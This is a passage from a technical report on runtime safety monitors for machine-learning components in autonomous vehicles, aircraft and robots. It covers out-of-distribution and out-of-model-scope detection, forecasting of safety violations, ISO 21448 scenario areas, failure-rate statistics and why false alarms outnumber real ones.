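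The images came from LARD, a public dataset made with Google Earth Studio. The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach zone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 4 degrees to either side. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) met the position and angle limits, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used the other 1,458, of 5 different runways, for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways. The detector's answer counted as right only if it marked the runway and nothing else, and if its box overlapped the true one enough. The overlap, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, had to be at least 0.7, while many applications accept 0.5.

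The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of the approach zone. It couldn't check the weather, because the dataset doesn't record it. The OOD monitor used the four image properties described above, and the OMS monitor was a box monitor on the last layer before the output. The results use three measures:

- **Safety gain:** the share of all images that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected.
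- **Residual hazard:** the share of all images that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted.
- **Availability cost:** the share of all images that the model got right and the monitor rejected.

The first two add up to the model's error rate of 20.2%. The last column below is calculated from the others as the safety gain divided by all rejections.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Justified rejections |
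|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Using all three monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images, and the model was wrong about only 24% of those (9.7/40.8). The remaining rejections, 31.1% of all images, were false alarms. Since the model was right about 79.8% of images, the monitors rejected 39% of the images it handled correctly (31.1/79.8).

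Rejecting images at random would be justified 20.2% of the time, because that is how often the model was wrong. The ODD and OOD monitors' rejections were justified only slightly more often than this, and only the OMS monitor did clearly better. Among the images that all three accepted, the model was still wrong 17.7% of the time. Most of the drop in residual hazard therefore came from handling fewer images. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject conditions the system wasn't designed for, even when the model's output is correct.

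Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain of 9.7% is close to 12.7%, the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images at random would also overlap very little. Dario and colleagues also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

In a second experiment, they degraded the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random pixel noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows four of the 15 cases, and each figure is a share of all images.

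| Degradation | Model wrong | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Noise, weakest | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Noise, strongest | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor left almost no hazard in fog and noise because it rejected nearly every image. In the strongest fog, it rejected 94% of the images that the model got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are relatively rare. They may be rare for aircraft meant to land in clear daylight, but a haul truck may work in dust every day. The monitor also missed most of the errors that medium frosted blur caused, apparently because the blur left the four properties within their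 usual ranges.

The OMS monitor failed in the opposite way. Under the strongest noise, it rejected only 6% of the images that the model got wrong but 46% of those it got right, so it did worse than chance. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the model's inner workings, so disturbances that affect the model affect the monitor too. Another possible reason is that a box monitor checks only the model's detections, so it has nothing to check if noise hides the runway and the model detects nothing.

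### Forecasting a safety violation

Even a perfect OMS monitor raises needless alarms when the model's errors are harmless, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) instead forecast whether the whole machine will break a safety limit.

In the main example, an aircraft taxis along a runway and must stay within 5 metres of the centre line. The safety metric is *y* = |*d*| − 5, where *d* is the aircraft's distance from the line in metres, so a value of zero or more is a violation. The forecaster uses recent values of *y*, recent outputs of the neural network that guides the aircraft, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a range of possible values of *y* for each of the next *h* seconds. For each second, the monitor calculates the value that *y* should stay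 below with a chosen probability *q* (the *q* quantile). It raises an alarm if the largest of these values is zero or more.

The quantile therefore acts as the threshold. Suppose an aircraft is 3.5 metres from the line and drifting outwards. The forecast for three seconds later has a median of −0.4 and a 99.5% quantile of 0.6. A monitor that uses the 99.5% quantile raises an alarm, but one that uses the median does not.

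Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxiing scenarios of about 200 seconds each, and also limited how far the aircraft's heading could deviate from the line. For driving, they used 175 episodes, averaging 17.5 seconds, from a simulated car that a neural network steered from camera images. Of the four forecasting models they compared, TFT, MQCNN and Seq2Seq predict all the future values at once, while DeepAR predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction to make the next. TFT was the best overall at forecasting violations in the next three seconds, which the researchers took as a person's minimum reaction time for taking over. The table gives TFT's results.

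| Safety limit | Quantile | Violations forecast | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the line | 0.5 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft within 5 m of the line | 0.995 | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 0.5 | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 0.995 | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane's centre line | 0.5 | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane's centre line | 0.995 | 98.5% | 60.5% |

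The first two rows may overstate how well the method works. In many runs, the aircraft kept following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, and it is easier to predict that such a violation will continue than that one will begin. Heading violations were rarer, and at the cautious setting about seven in ten alarms for them were false. Forecasts were generally less accurate at 12 seconds ahead than at three, and DeepAR did best at 12.

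The forecaster needs only the network's outputs, so a company can use it with a model whose supplier keeps the inner workings secret. But the machine must be able to measure or estimate the safety metric while it is working. An aircraft can use satellite positioning to measure its distance from a centre line, but a haul truck in dust has no such independent measure of its distance from a person, which is the metric it needs to forecast. Both test systems were simulated, and the weather stayed the same throughout each run.

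### Monitors for robots that follow instructions

For a VLA model that handles objects, there may be no single quantity to forecast, such as distance from a line. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, monitor the robot's progress instead. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to estimate how much of the task remains. They used only successful runs, in which the correct answer at time *t* of a run of length *T* was 1 − *t*/*T*, so nobody had to label the data by hand.

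While the robot is working, the score is the probe's estimate of how much of the task is left minus (1 − *t*/*μ*), where *t* is the time elapsed and *μ* is the average length of a successful run. If *μ* is 20 seconds, a robot should have 25% of the task left after 15 seconds. If the probe's estimate is 60%, the score is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if the threshold is lower than that. A slow run that would have succeeded can cause a false alarm. A failed task isn't always dangerous, so the score is at best an indirect measure of safety.

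Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. The probe scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 90.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One version of SAFE, a monitor that also learns from failed runs, reached 93.0%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of successful runs, the probe caught only 19% of failures by halfway through a run and 64% by the end.

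On a real robot arm, the researchers scored individual moments instead of whole runs. The equivalent figure was 87% for stacking blocks but 26% for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the activations may hardly change when beans spill. But when they trained the probe only on other tasks, it scored 84% on the beans. Each task had just 20 runs, so chance may have strongly affected both figures.

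*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, which combines two monitors. One checks whether the robot's successive planned movements agree, and the other uses a general vision-language model to assess the robot's progress. In one test, Sentinel caught every failure, but false alarms rose to 13% of successful runs. The 2024 vision-language models raised many more false alarms when given a single image instead of a video. The movement check may not work on other robots. In a simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues, it scored 47.7%, about the same as guessing.

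Early alarms are difficult to assess because an alarm raised before a failure starts could be a real warning or a false alarm that happened to precede the failure. In two groups of simulated tasks in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that read all of a robot model's activations gave earlier alarms than one that used selected features. But 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the simulator's recorded start of the failure, compared with 7% to 21% for the other monitor. Gao and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure warning time only between an alarm and a specified failure event. They add that an alarm isn't false just because the failure was then prevented.

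### What a monitor costs to run

A machine keeps moving while its monitor computes. The progress probe took only 0.026 milliseconds because it reuses activations the robot's model has already calculated. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from images, took 550 milliseconds on the same processor, during which a truck moving at 10 metres a second would travel 5.5 metres.

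Three of the forecasting models took about 2 milliseconds, however far ahead they predicted. DeepAR needed at least 10 milliseconds for 12-second forecasts with longer histories. Sharifi and colleagues note that a driverless racing series allows only 10 milliseconds for a full planning and control cycle. They measured the models' times on a data-centre processor, so an onboard computer may be slower. TFT used up to 700 megabytes, or 17.5% of the memory on a small onboard computer.

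Methods that run the model repeatedly take more computing time. If a detector takes 30 milliseconds per image, ten dropout runs take 300 milliseconds unless the hardware can do them in parallel. In that time, a lidar completes three more sweeps. Engineers can also build the monitor into the model and train the two together. Ferreira and colleagues point out that any change to the monitor then means retraining the whole model, while engineers can change a separate monitor on its own.

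### When the monitor and the model fail together

The chance of an undetected error is the probability that the model is wrong, multiplied by the probability that the monitor raises no alarm when the model is wrong. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. The system then misses 0.1% of people without an alarm. But if mud on the camera causes half the detector's errors and also disables the monitor, all of those errors (0.5%) go undetected, along with 10% of the rest (0.05%). The total is 0.55%, more than five times as much.

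Kaakai and Raffi's list of design principles from a French industrial programme therefore includes the rule that a monitor must not share a dangerous cause of failure with the model it checks. Many learned monitors break this rule to some extent, including box monitors and progress probes, which use the model's own activations as input. The runway test with noisy images shows that this dependence can have very bad results.

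Data from another sensor helps a monitor check a model's output. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that use lidar to check how a model has divided up a camera image, and others that compare detections from two cameras to find missed objects. These checks are suited to shape and position. Lidar can confirm that there is a flat object beside the road, but it generally can't confirm what a sign says. Separate sensors can also fail for the same reason. Thick dust, for example, affects both cameras and lidar.

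Shared training data is harder to deal with. If no training image shows a person lying down, a second detector trained on the same images may miss the person too, and both will classify the road as clear. An OOD monitor might flag the image, because it may differ enough from the training data. The monitor is less likely to help if the people who labelled the images overlooked distant pedestrians, because the detector learns to ignore those pedestrians and the monitor learns to treat such scenes as normal.

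A monitor's own training data can also have gaps. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports a real-robot test with cups in which the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those four ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned.

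## Situations nobody foresaw

Every training set has gaps, because a machine that works outdoors for years will encounter things that nobody thought to include. The specification for a haul truck's detector, for example, might cover only people, vehicles and rocks. Engineers often call events outside the training set unpredictable, but that word covers three separate problems with different remedies.

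The specification may not cover a situation. If a light aircraft makes an emergency landing on the haul road, no document specifies how the truck should respond. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives a more ordinary example, in which a car can't process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. More training images don't help until somebody decides on the correct response.

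A situation may be covered by the specification but missing from the training data. For example, an autonomous truck must stop for every vehicle, but its training images may not include a new model of water truck. The correct response is clear, so once the engineers know about the gap, they only need to collect the images.

A model may also respond unexpectedly to an ordinary input. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that took snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A truck's detector might learn to recognise pickups by the safety flags they carry, and miss one parked in clear daylight with its flag down. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, warns that a neural network can produce vastly different outputs from similar inputs, so two successful tests don't prove that the network is safe for every input between them.

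Dangerous scenarios can go unforeseen even when every relevant factor is known. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) attributes unknown dangerous scenarios to either an unknown factor or an unknown combination of known ones, such as glare, a slippery road and a car that suddenly cuts in. Twenty factors with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations.

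### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the danger that can arise when every part of a car works as built but its specification has a gap or its technology has a limit. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The table illustrates this for a car with automatic emergency braking.

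| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car brakes correctly for a stationary lorry, as it did in tests | Area 2: engineers have found that the car mistakes a certain road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered a carnival float, but the car would brake for it correctly | Area 3: the car would make the same mistake with another sign, but nobody has found out |

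Whether a scenario counts as hazardous depends on what a particular system does in it, so a software update can move a scenario from one area to another even when nothing on the road has changed.

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires engineers to evaluate the risk in area 2 and reduce it to an acceptable level by changing the system. For area 3, they must use statistical tests to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so finding a hundred scenarios that each occur once a century may do less to reduce risk than finding one that occurs every week.

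According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for working out how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. ISO's current edition, published in 2022 and now under review, added a section on monitoring vehicles in service, which is when some area 3 scenarios will first be discovered. The standard covers only road vehicles, but its four areas describe the situation of a mine's haul trucks equally well.

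### Two ways the data can change

When real conditions differ from training data, it helps to ask whether the correct labels have changed as well as the inputs, such as camera images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Hodge, Paterson and Habli, calls the difference covariate shift if only the inputs have changed and semantic shift if the labels have changed too.

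In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the correct answer for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), doesn't. For example, a forklift whose detector was trained on daytime images may start working at night. The images are darker, but the detector should still label the people in them as people.

In a semantic shift, the labels or their meanings change. A warehouse might introduce a delivery robot that fits none of the detector's categories. Or a building site might start using orange cones, which used to mark a closed lane, to mark the lane for driverless dump trucks. The cones would look the same in the images, but the trucks should now enter a lane they previously had to avoid.

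Better lighting could solve the forklift's problem, and its detector may work even without it. But if the classifier has no category for the new robot, it can't label the robot correctly, however clear the image is. Shifts also differ in speed. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot, and recommend monitoring over several time scales to detect both.

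Error rates can rise without anything new appearing if rare cases become more common. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to produce more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people who are standing and 20% of people who are crouching. If 2% of the people in its view are crouching, it misses 1.4% of people overall. If a repair crew moves in and the share crouching rises to 30%, it misses 6.7%.

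### Why new does not mean dangerous

Many researchers have built monitors that treat unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs as dangerous. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should instead detect out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, those on which the model is wrong. An OOD monitor stops useful work unnecessarily when the model handles an unfamiliar input well, and it misses errors the model makes on familiar inputs.

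They add that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. In one example, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When the photographs were brightened in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A monitor that rejects every photograph at the first brighter level discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. If it accepts them all, about a fifth of the answers it lets through are wrong. Either way, it doesn't catch the network's errors on 6.3% of the ordinary photographs.

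Guérin and colleagues paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets showed new categories of object, three had changes such as blur or extra brightness, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to fool a network. Running two networks on each pairing gave 54 tests. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it would catch.

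Images from new categories were the easiest case, because a network can't correctly label an image whose category it doesn't have. But the perfect detector still caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It caught fewer errors with altered images and adversarial attacks, and it also rejected many correct answers in those cases.

The choice of test also affected which of six real monitors looked best. A box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage didn't appear when the researchers scored the monitors on spotting unfamiliar images. One simple change, leaving out the training images that the network got wrong, raised the average share of errors the box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in the share of its alarms that were false.

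These tests used small pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers, and no machine acted on the results. The percentages also depend on how many unfamiliar images the researchers mixed in, and a working machine may meet far fewer. Suppose 1% of a truck's images are unfamiliar, and its model is wrong about all of them and 5% of the rest. A perfect OOD detector would then catch only 17% of the errors (1/5.95).

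### What the 2025 and 2026 work adds

Dario and colleagues ran a runway test in 2026 in which the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor did hardly better than random rejection. The result supports the argument on a task closer to those real machines perform.

Hodge and colleagues report that some researchers still equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They give the example of a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, because the colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions, but neural networks are often highly uncertain in such cases. Hodge and colleagues therefore want detectors that respond only to changes relevant to the task. But they also defend some caution about novelty, because a safety case assumes certain operating conditions. A machine outside those conditions may be safe, but nobody has the evidence to guarantee it.

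*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the model's internal description of the scene. It defines an input as out of scope if the internal features on which the model normally bases its answer are absent, which can happen even when the image looks valid and the model produces a confident answer. Unlike the definition Guérin and colleagues use, this one excludes an input even if the model answers correctly without those features. Rejecting such lucky guesses makes the system somewhat less available to a pilot or a truck, but a monitor can look for missing features during operation, when the correct answer is not known.

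No detector is certain to recognise everything new. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If every lorry in the training images carried its load within its sides, the task did not require the network to represent overhanging loads. The network may then produce the same internal description for a lorry with a steel pipe sticking out as for any other lorry, and a monitor that reads this description cannot detect the pipe.

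The performance of such a detector is also hard to measure. Engineers can calculate its false-alarm rate from ordinary data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that they can't calculate what share of all out-of-scope cases it catches, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Detection of one specific kind of out-of-scope case is easier to measure. In the paper's example, a component is meant for use in Germany, and driving abroad makes up half of the out-of-scope cases. A check that detects 99% of trips abroad then catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. The figure of one half is an estimate, though, and the check doesn't cover the other half of the cases.

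### How long a machine must run without failing

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar whose participants considered it an unsolved challenge to verify AI decisions in situations nobody can foresee. But engineers can measure how often a machine fails without foreseeing the causes.

If dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate *r*, the probability of having none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit *A* requires running the machines without a failure until e^(−*AT*) falls to 0.05. That takes *T* = −ln(0.05)/*A* hours, or almost exactly 3/*A*, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives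 the same formula from an annex to ISO 21448, where it sets the distance that test cars must drive.

Showing that the machines meet a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 machines that each work 6,000 hours a year would reach that total in half a year. Safety engineers limit the most critical systems to one failure per billion hours, and the same fleet would need 500 years to show that it meets that limit.

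Even a machine twice as safe as the limit requires, with one failure per 2 million hours, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by running for 3 million hours without a failure. Betschinske and colleagues warn that engineers can't simply extend the test after a failure, because that would give unsafe systems extra chances to pass. Engineers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then takes 4.7 million hours.

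The calculation also rests on assumptions that real fleets break:

- Failures must be independent. A thousand trucks with the same model have the same weaknesses, so a new safety vest that confuses the detector could cause failures at every site in the same week.
- The test hours must resemble later use. Half a year from April to September includes no northern winter.
- The software must stay the same. After an update, engineers have to decide how much of the test to repeat, a cost that this report covers later.
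- Somebody must notice every dangerous failure. A truck that narrowly passes a person it didn't detect may leave no record of the event.

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving. One is to measure near misses, which are more common than collisions, and extrapolate from them. In the studies they cite, this method greatly reduced the driving needed, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a near miss. None of the ten methods can fully replace tests on real roads.

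### How many kinds of event are still unseen

Engineers can also use a fleet's logs to estimate how often something new will happen. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next event is of a new kind as *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of logged events and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If 40 kinds occur once each in 10,000 events, the estimated probability is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

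The reasoning is that each of those 40 events was unlike anything else in the log. If someone picked one of the 10,000 events at random, there would be a 0.4% chance that the other 9,999 included nothing like it. The next event has about the same chance of being unlike anything already in the log.

If the fleet logs 1,000 events a day, about four a day will at first be of a new kind. Most of these may be harmless, but if one in 100 were dangerous, the fleet would encounter a dangerous one about every 25 days. Nobody can estimate that share in advance from the log.

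The estimate assumes that the events are independent draws from conditions that don't change, so it doesn't apply to a new site or season. It also depends on how people sort events. If they split "animal" into dogs, foxes and kangaroos, more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. If the software logs one fox as 30 events because it was in view for 30 lidar sweeps, the fox no longer counts as a kind seen once, and the estimate falls. Anything the machine fails to register is missing from the log.

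A large log can also, by chance, contain no examples of a specific danger. Betschinske and colleagues mention a method for calculating the probability that a type of scenario with a given frequency hasn't yet appeared in the data. If events are independent, a type that occurs once in every 10,000 events on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000 events.

### Searching for failures in simulation

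Engineers can try to produce unforeseen situations in a simulator before they occur in practice. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that turn a general difficulty, such as clutter or a narrow passage, into a detailed simulated layout. If a navigation system breaks a safety limit while driving through the layout, for example by passing too close to an obstacle, the software flags the layout as an area 3 scenario. Strictly speaking, the scenario then belongs in area 2, because the engineers now know about it.

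Choosing what to simulate is difficult because each trial takes a lot of computing. Sharifi developed a method that searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of a scenario and a model's behaviour. It splits the problem into smaller searches that evolve together. In a case study of an autonomous vehicle, the method was more effective and efficient than a standard genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most promising candidates.

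Such searches are good at finding unknown combinations of known factors but much less useful for finding unknown factors, because a simulator can only combine what somebody has built into it. If its library has no aircraft, the search will never put one on the haul road. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to write a scenario description that covers every real-world influence, and they found no specific thresholds in the literature for how much coverage is enough.

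Engineers cannot estimate a failure rate from the number of failures a search finds alone, because the search is designed to target scenarios likely to cause failures. They also need to know how often each scenario occurs in reality, which requires data from the road.

### Narrower operating conditions

Another response is to keep the machine away from places where surprises are common, although this limits what it can do. A fenced warehouse has no cyclists or carnival floats, and a shuttle on one fixed route meets fewer kinds of junction than a taxi. Hodge and colleagues say that engineers already reduce the ODD when they find conditions that the training data covers poorly.

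*When and How Severely* (2026) tested VLA models for driving in six scenarios with artificial sensor noise. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario, along with a cap on how often severe errors may occur. This would let a car keep driving in more conditions, but the car would have to recognise which scenario it is in, and it would apply the wrong limit if it mistook a demanding scenario for an easy one.

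Restricting a machine to a narrow operational design domain (ODD) doesn't eliminate novelty. The National Academies describe many working environments as open worlds, where new objects turn up even when the machine is within its ODD. Warehouse operators can exclude the public, but they can't anticipate every shape of parcel or everything that might fall off a shelf.

### Large pretrained models

A model trained on a large part of the internet may recognise things that are missing from a truck's training data. For example, it might identify a light aircraft on a haul road and work out that the truck should stop well short of it. Hodge and colleagues describe several attempts to use such knowledge.

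In one test, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, picked out unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy. It was given only the names of the unfamiliar categories, so the test doesn't show that CLIP would flag a category nobody had thought of. Another approach describes normal conditions in words, such as a clear, bright and open road, and flags images that don't fit. Nobody has to list the unusual conditions in advance, but the approach may also flag harmless changes.

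Other systems use a pretrained model to decide what to do. AESOP compares the current situation with the robot's earlier experience, and if the situation is unfamiliar, a large language model helps choose a fallback, such as where to land or stop. FORTRESS generates new fallback plans while the robot is moving. It treats a plan as safe if it doesn't come close to a known type of failure, so the plan could still lead to an unknown type.

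Test scores for these models may be too high, because an object that is new to the robot may have been in the pretraining data. Hodge and colleagues also warn that slight noise can sharply reduce the models' accuracy, and that further training for a specific task can make them worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, CLIP dates from 2021, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 would recognise.

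Speed is a separate problem. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on OOD detection give running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. Robometer, one of the robot monitors described earlier, needed about half a second per estimate, which is too slow to check every camera image.

A machine can save time by running a quick novelty check on every image and the large model only after an alarm. If a truck starts to slow down as soon as the quick check raises an alarm, the large model has more time to identify what is ahead. But the truck then also slows down for every false alarm, even if the large model later finds that the road is clear.

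## Why false alarms outnumber real ones

A working machine is safe nearly all the time, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than the real hazards do. Let *p* be the share of episodes that contain a hazard, *d* the detection rate (the share of hazardous episodes that the monitor flags) and *f* its false-alarm rate per episode. The share of alarms that are real is then:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

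Suppose a truck on a haul road meets a hazard on one trip in 10,000. Its monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe trips. In a million trips there are 100 hazards, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 safe trips. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or one in 102.

Detecting more hazards would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every one would be right only once in 101 alarms. To make about half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, roughly the rate at which hazards occur. The share of real alarms also depends on where the machine works. At a busy loading area where one trip in 100 involves a hazard, half of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

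This problem is older than learned monitors. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) warned that, because collisions are so rare, a collision could be unlikely after any given alarm even if the system was sensitive and had a low false-alarm rate.

### Why good test scores can mislead

Failures are rare, so researchers often test monitors on data with far more failures than a working machine would meet. In the progress-probe test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, half of the runs were failures. Their probe caught 64% of failures and flagged 5% of successful runs, which means about 93% of its alarms on such a test are correct. If only one run in 100 failed, the figure would be 11%.

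Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran one type of monitor on two datasets with very different collision rates. Their RiskMonitor reads the inner workings of a driving model and the paths it predicts for other road users, then estimates whether the car's planned path will bring it within a metre of another road user, which the researchers count as a collision. By that definition, 8% of the plans led to a collision in recorded city driving, compared with 50% in a simulator built around dangerous scenarios.

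The monitor scored a dangerous plan above a safe one 90% of the time in the recorded driving and 87% of the time in the simulator. These percentages don't depend on how common dangerous plans are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. The table gives results at three thresholds. Its false-alarm rates follow from the published figures for recorded driving, and the last column applies them to a road where one plan in 10,000 is dangerous.

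| Dangerous plans detected | Safe plans flagged | Correct alarms, recorded driving | Correct alarms, simulator | Correct alarms if 1 plan in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 93% | 96% | 1 in 70 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 63% | 95% | 1 in 520 |
| 70% | 10.4% | 37% | 90% | 1 in 1,500 |

Each row has a lower threshold than the one above it. Lowering the threshold enough to raise detection from 30% to 70% multiplies the false-alarm rate by about 50. The recorded driving covers only 150 short scenes, so the 63% in the middle row is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 41% to 88%).

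Other popular scores hide the same problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares robot monitors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The haul-truck monitor above would score 99% on this measure despite raising 101 false alarms for every real one. Ordinary accuracy is no better, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99% of trips. It is more useful to compare a monitor with one that raises alarms at random, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does in its tests. Random alarms are correct as often as hazards occur, so they would be right half the time on a test where half the cases are hazardous, and once in 10,000 on the haul road.

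Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a score that better separates safe situations from dangerous ones, which general-purpose models don't necessarily provide. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether models that watch video can warn of danger at the right moment. Models that detected more hazards also tended to raise more false alarms, and none combined high detection with few false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56.2% of hazardous clips from daily life but only 6.2% of those from driving. It also gave at least one false warning in 81.9% of the harmless driving clips. Most of its errors in hazardous driving clips were warnings that came before the hazard began, perhaps because the model mistakes ordinary traffic for danger.

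### From frames to hours

A monitor that checks every camera frame has many chances to be wrong. At ten frames a second, it checks 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per frame gives 3.6 wrongly flagged frames an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate below 0.003%.

The published rate may be calculated over something other than frames. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) used a model to predict when drivers would take back control from an assistance system. At one setting, the model wrongly flagged 5.3% of short time intervals but 10.0% of the longer windows that contained them. Neither figure is the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

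Several flagged frames can also belong to one alarm. Xiong and colleagues therefore count an unbroken run of flagged frames as a single event, and call it false if no dangerous plan occurs during the run or in the next three seconds. They tested RiskMonitor with four driving models. It caught between 34% and 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the driving model, when they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and between 71% and 84% when they allowed one every 30 seconds.

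Those rates would be intolerable in a working vehicle. But the researchers had only 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. By the rule of three, even a monitor with no false alarms in 50 minutes could have a true rate of up to 3.6 an hour.

*BATON* (2026) set a limit of one false alarm per driving hour for predicting when drivers would take over. Under that limit, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers. Drivers may take over for reasons other than danger, so this isn't a detection rate for hazards, but it shows how much a realistic limit on false alarms can reduce detection.

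### Waiting for several frames to agree

A simple persistence filter can reduce false alarms by ignoring flags that don't last. Suppose the monitor must flag three frames in a row before the truck reacts. If errors in different frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per frame would fall to 0.01% × 0.01% × 0.01%, or one in a trillion. At ten frames a second, that would be one false alarm in about 28 million hours.

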